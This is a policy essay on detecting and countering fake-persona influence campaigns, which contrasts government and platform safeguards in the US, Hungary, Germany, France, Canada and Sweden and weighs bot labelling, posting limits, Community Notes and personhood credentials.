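Some coverage of X's announcement left the opposite impression. Axios headlined its report *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*. In Alabama, Senator Tommy Tuberville, the Republican candidate for governor, had told business leaders earlier in August that "we're getting a lot of negative propaganda from China" about data centres, according to Alabama Daily News. His Democratic opponent, Doug Jones, wanted a one-year moratorium on data centres. X's announcement could only make Tuberville's claim sound more convincing, although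 accounts that nobody followed could not have influenced Jones's supporters.

Other foreign accounts did have an audience. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) identified a Facebook page, "Indiana Life", which was run from Bangladesh, had 44,000 followers and repeatedly warned that data centres would harm the state. A sister page covered Kansas. The people running such pages may simply be using a popular subject to earn advertising income. The pages mislead readers about where they come from, but they are not evidence of a Chinese campaign.

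### The separate claims about money

The lawmakers' claims about funding deserve more attention than their claims about bots. On 10 June Senator Tom Cotton wrote to the Justice Department asking it to investigate (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton to DOJ*, 2026). He accepted that Americans had valid concerns about energy costs and natural resources, but alleged that China was the ultimate source of money for a network of American non-profits. The network's funder, Neville Roy Singham, is an American businessman who lives in Shanghai. By July, according to a Fox News report cited by Gooden and colleagues, a grand jury was investigating Singham's funding of left-wing groups.

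If China does secretly pay for an American campaign group, the group deceives the public about who is speaking, probably more effectively than 200 fake accounts would. The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) requires groups that campaign at a foreign government's direction to register. Investigators can test the claim with bank records and correspondence, without scanning millions of social media accounts.

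The lawmakers had not yet published proof of this. Cotton wrote that foreign-funded charities had given more than $2 billion to American advocacy groups, "with a significant portion" going to those driving the campaign against data centres, but he did not say how much. Singham is American, so his money is foreign only if someone abroad supplies it. Several of the accused groups denied receiving any Chinese funding. Cotton also complained about a panel where Senator Bernie Sanders hosted two speakers affiliated with the Chinese government, but a public panel is not covert. Even proof against one group would not show that the residents suing in Utah were acting for anyone else.

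### When an incumbent removes the defences

An incumbent may also gain by closing the bodies that look for foreign influence. In December 2024 Congress let the mandate of the State Department's Global Engagement Center lapse, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed its small successor in April 2025. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under FARA only for conduct resembling traditional espionage. The FBI and the Justice Department had therefore given up much of this work by the time Guthrie and Cotton asked them for help in 2026. Cotton complained that nobody in Singham's network had been charged under FARA, and Bondi's instruction may be part of the reason.

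Critics argue that the United States lost its ability to tell a serious operation from a trivial one. DiResta, a former member of the Stanford Internet Observatory, notes that the takedown X announced was its first public one in years. Sarah Rogers, the State Department official who had accused Stanford of censorship by proxy, welcomed it as "a shift toward counterspeech and exposure". DiResta replies that this was no shift, since Stanford and the old Twitter had exposed such networks for years.

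Closing these bodies could help an incumbent whom a foreign network favours, because fewer people would be looking for the network. Closing them also gives officials and friendly companies more say over which foreign campaigns the public hears about. These possible advantages do not prove that the administration acted to obtain them.

Supporters of the closures say they ended censorship. Rubio accused the State Department office of spending millions to "silence and censor" Americans. Their strongest example is a $100,000 grant from the Global Engagement Center to the Global Disinformation Index, a British organisation that rates news sites so that advertisers can avoid risky ones. Its list of the ten riskiest American outlets consisted mostly of conservative and libertarian publications. The grant was for work abroad, but an American agency was still supporting an organisation whose ratings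 could cost lawful American publishers their income, much as Hungary's office frightened advertisers away from Telex.

Supporters also have a serious complaint about the FBI. In 2020 it warned platforms to expect leaks from Russian hackers, and Facebook then limited the reach of a New York Post story about the laptop of Hunter Biden, the son of the Democratic candidate. The laptop was genuine, and Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Facebook's parent company, wrote in 2024 that Facebook should not have demoted the story. These examples are good reasons to stop paying organisations that rate American media and to be much stricter about official warnings, but not to stop the FBI from investigating foreign agents.

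### Abolition or control?

Telex's *This office was the embodiment of corruption* (2026) reports that Márton Melléthei-Barna, who proposed the bill to abolish Hungary's office, told parliament to close the office rather than fine-tune or rename it. The Venice Commission likewise advised Poland to repeal its law. Both were right about these bodies, because Hungary and Poland already had prosecutors and courts that could deal with real foreign agents. The new bodies added a way to accuse people without meeting a court's standard of proof.

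That argument does not extend to finding and removing fake accounts. South Korea's agents broke existing laws, and a country with no means of detection would have had more trouble catching them. In the American case, the harm came from accusations about China, which O'Leary and Burgum had made before either company published anything. If OpenAI and X had not looked for the accounts, the accusations would have continued, and Linvill would have had no screenshots to check them against.

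The cases also differ greatly in how long it took to correct an abuse. Correction took an election in Hungary and more than five years in South Korea's courts. The press reported Linvill's findings the day after X's announcement, because a university had kept the data. Politicians could ignore the findings, but voters and journalists could at least compare them with the politicians' claims.

Better controls cannot make every power safe, however, because an incumbent can often replace the people who are supposed to apply them. Hungary's office was independent on paper from the day it opened. A legislature should therefore consider how the least scrupulous government it can realistically expect would use a new power. Such a government could do limited damage with a power to remove accounts if it had to prove to a court that one operator controlled them all. It could do far more damage with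 an office that publishes the names of people it suspects of serving foreigners.

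## Which safeguards and alternatives would limit error and abuse?

In Germany, only the Federal Constitutional Court can ban a political party. For a nationwide party, only the federal government or one of the two chambers of parliament may apply for a ban, and six of the eight judges who hear such cases must agree. In 2003, three judges were enough to stop a first attempt to ban the NPD. The intelligence services had paid informants among the party's leaders, and the three judges thought the court could no longer tell how much of the party's conduct came from the state.

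### The AfD in court

The domestic intelligence service, the Federal Office for the Protection of the Constitution (BfV), sorts organisations into three stages. For a "test case" it reads only public material. For a "suspected case" it may also use covert methods such as informants, and for a "confirmed extremist" group it can justify intrusive methods more easily. The statute does not explicitly set out these labels. The Cologne Administrative Court (VG Köln) explained in *Verfassungsschutz darf Alternative für Deutschland vorläufig nicht als gesichert extremistische Bestrebung einstufen* (2026) that the grading follows from proportionality, which requires the intensity of surveillance to vary with the evidence.

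Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party and the country's largest opposition party, has challenged the BfV in court at every stage. In 2019 VG Köln stopped the BfV from publicly calling the party a test case. The AfD then failed in three successive courts to overturn the label "suspected case", although the BfV acknowledged that in 2022 the party won an order against the claim that one of its factions had 7,000 members. In May 2025 the BfV announced that it had classified the whole party as "confirmed extremist". The court suspended that classification in February 2026, which left the AfD at the second of the three levels (Shelton and Hallam 2026, *German intelligence must pause extremist label for AfD*).

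The judges were sufficiently certain that some people in the AfD were working against the democratic order, but they did not find that these people shaped the party as a whole. A platform has to make the same distinction when it finds fake accounts inside a real movement, such as the American opposition to data centres.

Some courts have ruled against the AfD. A Bavarian court allowed the state's intelligence office to keep watching the party in Bavaria, according to *Urteil* (2026), and MiGAZIN's *AfD Niedersachsen* (2026) reports that judges in Lüneburg provisionally upheld the "confirmed" label for the Lower Saxony branch. The intelligence offices had to defend each label with evidence about the organisation they had labelled.

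The German system is much weaker on speed and notice. VG Köln held that the BfV did not have to hear the AfD before upgrading its classification, and the party says it received the underlying report only after suing. The BfV suspended the label while the case ran, according to Daily Sabah, but the label was already public. Knauth (2026) reports in *Köln* that the full hearing will begin on 10 March 2027, and the loser can appeal, so a similar process would be too slow for a campaign volunteer who loses an account.

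The case also raised the problem of 2003 in a new form. The AfD complained that countless "digital agents" of the state were active online and that the state should not use evidence it had created itself. The BfV replied that the party had not identified any documented statement that such agents had provoked. That is a reasonable answer, but outsiders can hardly identify the agents. An agency that runs its own fake personas should therefore disclose them in confidence to whoever judges its evidence.

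### Six rules for detection

German practice suggests rules for using AI to look for persona networks, though some of these rules have to go further than German law.

1. The people who run the detector should not decide what happens to the accounts. Reviewers with their own access to login records should decide on suspensions, and a court should decide on penalties.
2. The defender should publish the evidence required for each measure before a campaign starts, when nobody knows which side the detector will flag.
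3. After removing a network, the defender should give outside researchers the posts and the reasons for linking the accounts. It can keep the exact detection signals secret.
4. Users should get notice and a quick appeal. In the last weeks of a campaign, an account should come back automatically if reviewers miss a deadline of, say, 48 hours.
5. Auditors should measure false positives separately for the groups most at risk.
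6. The power should lapse on a fixed date unless a legislature renews it.

German law also requires stronger evidence for harsher measures. Koch notes in *Parteiverbot und „politisches Ermessen“ am Beispiel der AfD* that the conditions for observing a party differ from those for banning it, although findings from observation may be useful in ban proceedings.

The audit requirement takes the most work to meet. If a detector examines *n* accounts known to be real and flags none of them, auditors can be about 95% confident that its false positive rate is below 3/*n*. For each group they test, they therefore need 300 real accounts to show a rate below 1%, and 3,000 to show a rate below 0.1%. A platform could find these accounts by recording its users' ethnicity and politics, but that record would be dangerous. Asking trade unions, diaspora associations and fan clubs for volunteers would be safer,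 although the people who most fear being watched would probably not come forward.

Expiry dates limit government powers less than they appear to. Germany limited many of the surveillance powers it adopted after the attacks of September 2001 to five years, but parliament extended them three times and made them permanent in 2020. An expiry date helps mainly if the government must publish error figures before the vote on renewal, because members of parliament then have evidence to debate.

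### Three state bodies that cannot remove a post

France, Canada and Sweden have each given officials the job of finding or announcing foreign influence without the power to silence anyone.

| | Viginum (France, 2021) | Election-incident protocol (Canada, 2019) | Psychological Defence Agency (Sweden, 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | A unit under the prime minister | Five senior civil servants | An agency under the defence ministry |
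| What they may do | Analyse public posts and expose foreign operations | Warn the public during a campaign | Analyse foreign operations, give warnings and train people |
| What they may not do | Remove posts | Remove posts or alter the vote | Remove posts or police Swedes' opinions |
| Main check | An ethics committee chaired by a member of France's highest administrative court | All five must agree, and an outsider reviews each election | A mandate limited to foreign influence |

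Viginum's great advantage is that others can check its work. In February 2024 it published a technical report on "Portal Kombat", a network of 193 websites that spread Russian propaganda, and journalists could visit the sites themselves. Its founding decree covers foreign operations that spread "manifestly inaccurate or misleading" claims artificially and on a large scale. That definition keeps it away from French campaigners, but it also requires a judgement about what is true. Fake American personas that complain about real electricity bills might fall outside it. A French Senate inquiry in 2024 considered Viginum useful enough to want it strengthened, but that is little evidence of how often it is wrong.

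Canada's evaluations are the most instructive. Its panel may make an announcement only if an incident, or several together, threatens the country's ability to hold a free and fair election. The prime minister cannot veto the announcement. The panel made no announcement in 2019 and again made none in 2021, when misleading stories about the Conservatives and one of their candidates, Kenny Chiu, circulated on Chinese-language media. Morris Rosenberg, a former senior official who reviewed the 2021 election, suggested that the government study whether to announce less serious incidents too. During the 2025 campaign, officials announced such incidents at regular briefings. They described an operation on the Chinese app WeChat about the Liberal leader, Mark Carney, without suggesting that it endangered the election.

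Canada's model is better than Romania's, where voters learned of the intelligence only after the first round of the election. Canada sets a high threshold for raising an alarm and a lower one for sharing information, so officials can report a small operation without exaggerating it. But the five civil servants on Canada's panel owe their posts to the prime minister, and their silence can help an incumbent as much as a warning can.

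Sweden's agency puts more weight on preparing the audience, including by training officials and journalists. In 2022 it publicly countered a campaign claiming that Swedish social services kidnapped Muslim children. Some parents had real complaints about the removal of their children, so officials had to correct the rumour without treating those parents as agents of the campaign. The agency's results are hard to measure because there is no record of people ignoring a false story. Lai doubts that public resilience is enough, because state propaganda in Taiwan is now outmatching volunteer fact-checking that worked well for years.

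### Making automation visible

Some measures apply to everyone, so they avoid the hardest question, which is who is fake. Like the social model of self-defence, they try to change conditions rather than target suspects.

Germany's Interstate Media Treaty, in force since November 2020, allows bots on social networks but requires anyone who posts automatically generated content to say so if the account looks like a person's. Langensteiner (2022), in *The digital “militant democracy”*, interprets the treaty as militant democracy applied online, but finds that many of the new rules on platforms still lack precision. The term "automatically generated", for example, clearly covers content from a program that posts by itself, but an operator who approves each AI-written comment with a click could argue that a person posted it.

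Article 50 of the EU's AI Act divides the duty to disclose AI use between providers and publishers. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, and must put machine-readable marks in what their models generate. Those who publish AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. Most of these duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but under a deal that EU negotiators reached in May, providers of generators already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks.

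An operator in St Petersburg is unlikely to comply with a duty to label bots. The duty is more useful to honest companies, and to platforms that want a reason to remove accounts regardless of the opinions they post. But labelling honest bots may make unlabelled personas look more human. In 2020 Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that when some false headlines carried a warning, readers believed the unmarked false ones more.

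Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed about 1,600 Americans policy arguments written by AI. Most readers who saw a label saying that AI wrote the arguments believed it, but the label did not make the arguments less persuasive. This weakens the case for using labels to make propaganda less persuasive. It matters less for synthetic consensus, where the label is meant to stop readers from counting the author as another citizen, an effect the experiment did not test.

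Disclosing that an account is automated does little to reduce anonymity, because the label doesn't identify the person behind it. But if readers learn to treat every label as a sign of fraud, people who use AI to write in a second language are most at risk.

### Limits on posting and on faked popularity

A limit on posts, replies or forwards slows every account equally. In April 2020 WhatsApp stopped users from sending a much-forwarded message to more than one chat at a time, and reported that such forwarding fell by 70%. A simulation by Philipe Melo and colleagues (2019) suggested that forwarding limits can delay a message considerably but rarely stop a very popular one. The delay is still useful if a correction can arrive in the meantime.

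A persona network can evade a posting limit by adding accounts. If each account may post 20 times a day, an operator who wants 20,000 posts a day needs 1,000 accounts. Anton Dek and colleagues (2025) tracked what sellers charge for the text-message code that verifies a new account, and the average was about $0.10 for a British number and $4.93 for a Japanese one. Verifying 1,000 accounts would therefore cost about $100 with British numbers or about $4,900 with Japanese ones. Schroeder and colleagues say that technical defences should aim to raise attackers' costs, since none will be foolproof. By that standard, a posting limit achieves little where accounts are cheap. Stricter checks on who buys a SIM card make accounts more expensive, but they also remove every customer's anonymity.

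Platforms can also change how they count approval. A formula from survey statistics shows one way. If *n* accounts tend to like the same posts, with an average correlation of *ρ*, they carry about as much independent information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) accounts.

Under this rule, fifty accounts with a correlation of 0.5 would count as about two, while fifty with a correlation of 0.02 would count as 25. The platform doesn't accuse anyone or remove anything. But fifty union members who support one another's posts would also count as about two, so the rule favours people who act alone over people who organise. A platform should use it to decide what to recommend to people who don't follow the accounts, and should not change followers' feeds.

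X's Community Notes, which lets users add corrections to posts, already requires agreement between people who usually disagree. Its model predicts each rating of a note as

*μ* + *a* + *b* + *f*₁*f*₂,

where *μ* is the average rating, *a* is how generous the rater is, *b* is how helpful the note is, and *f*₁*f*₂ is how well the note fits the rater's viewpoint. X generally publishes a note once *b* reaches about 0.4. Fifty raters from one camp mostly raise the viewpoint term, so they cannot easily push a note through. An operator could still invent personas in both camps. In simulations by Bao Tran Truong and colleagues (2025), a coordinated minority of 5–20% of raters could suppress helpful notes that they targeted. The method raises the cost of faking agreement but does not remove the need to look for networks.

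### Proving that there is one person per account

The most ambitious proposal would let people prove that they are human without saying who they are. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues (2024) set it out in *Personhood credentials*. It works in four steps:

1. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that an applicant is a real person who has not already received a credential.
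2. The person's phone stores a secret key.
3. When the person joins a platform, the phone proves that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one.
4. The phone also computes a pseudonym from the secret key and the platform's name. The same person always gets the same pseudonym on that platform and a different one elsewhere.

The platform can then limit each person to one account, or five, and the issuer cannot follow the person across the internet even if the two cooperate. An operator who wants a thousand personas would need to rent credentials from many people, which would bring back the old difficulty of hiring a crowd. A credential holder could still let AI write every post.

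The largest deployment is World, an iris-scanning project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It had verified more than 12 million people by mid-2025. That shows many people will enrol, but not that enrolment reduces covert influence. Regulators have objected to the way World recruited people. In January 2025, Brazil banned it from paying for scans because poor people might feel unable to refuse the money, and a Kenyan court later ordered it to delete data it had collected there.

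EU governments are building a similar system, a digital identity wallet that they must offer citizens by the end of 2026. Its use is meant to be voluntary. Adler and colleagues' scheme depends on preventing issuers and services from combining their records to identify users. In 2024 a group of cryptographers warned that the wallet's planned design did not prevent this.

Crude identity checks can be dangerous, as South Korea's experience shows. From 2007, the country required large websites to verify commenters' real identities. In 2011, hackers stole the data of about 35 million users of one company's services. The Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the rule a year later, partly because it saw no clear drop in illegal posts.

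Even a well-designed credential can exclude people. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity, and an undocumented migrant may have papers but fear showing them. Adler and colleagues would allow several issuers, so that a charity could vouch for someone the state does not. But each extra issuer makes the scheme easier to cheat as well as fairer, because one person can collect a credential from every issuer.

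Credentials also make mistakes worse. Today, someone who is wrongly suspended can open another account, but a credential holder would return under the same pseudonym and stay banned. Because of this, and because credentials leave some people out, platforms should keep them optional. They could let readers choose to see how many likes came from verified people, while still letting unverified people post.

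### When the people in charge are the danger

All these safeguards depend on who applies them, and in one German state that has recently changed. The AfD won 44% of the vote in Saxony-Anhalt in September 2026, according to Axios' *Far-right win in state election tests Germany's political firewall* (2026). By 8 December its candidate, Ulrich Siegmund, had taken office as head of Germany's first AfD-led state government, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Newsblog zur Ministerpräsidentenwahl in Sachsen-Anhalt* (2026). State governments run their own intelligence offices, and Saxony-Anhalt's had classed the local AfD as confirmed extremist. n-tv's *Verfassungsschützer wollen sich vor AfD-Regierung schützen* (2026) had warned that an AfD government would probably replace some of the office's staff. Siegmund had already accused the conservatives then in power of using the service to spy on opponents,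 according to Reuters' *German far-right party takes aim at domestic security services* (2026).

Federal officials prepared to withhold some secrets, mainly about Russia, from Saxony-Anhalt (Meduza's *Germany wants to restrict Saxony-Anhalt’s access to classified information on Russia* (2026), citing The New York Times). They could do this because Germany divides domestic intelligence between a federal office and sixteen states, so a party that wins one state does not control the rest. But the officials were also restricting an elected government led by a party that no court had banned. n-tv's *Innenminister wollen Geheimdaten-Schutz vor AfD prüfen* (2026) notes that not all the criticism came from the AfD.

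Dividing powers among institutions can slow their capture, but it will not restrain a government that controls parliament, the courts and the regulators at once. In December 2024 Germany wrote the basic structure of its Constitutional Court into the constitution, including the number of judges and their twelve-year terms, so a bare majority can no longer pack the court. But the rule that judges must be elected by a two-thirds majority remains in ordinary law, so a bare majority can still change it.

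A better reply, drawn from the Hungarian case, is to choose powers that would be of little use to a government that wanted to abuse them. A posting limit is hard to aim at one party, although a government could punish platforms selectively for breaking it, a risk that Schroeder and colleagues see in any badly designed mandate. Giving a single office the power to issue personhood credentials is more dangerous, because a government that controlled it could silence a critic by refusing to renew a credential. A list of suspected foreign personas is nearly as dangerous, because it includes every real person whom the detector flagged by mistake. Defenders can reduce that danger by deleting the flags on an account once reviewers clear it, so that a later government that replaces the reviewers cannot search those records.
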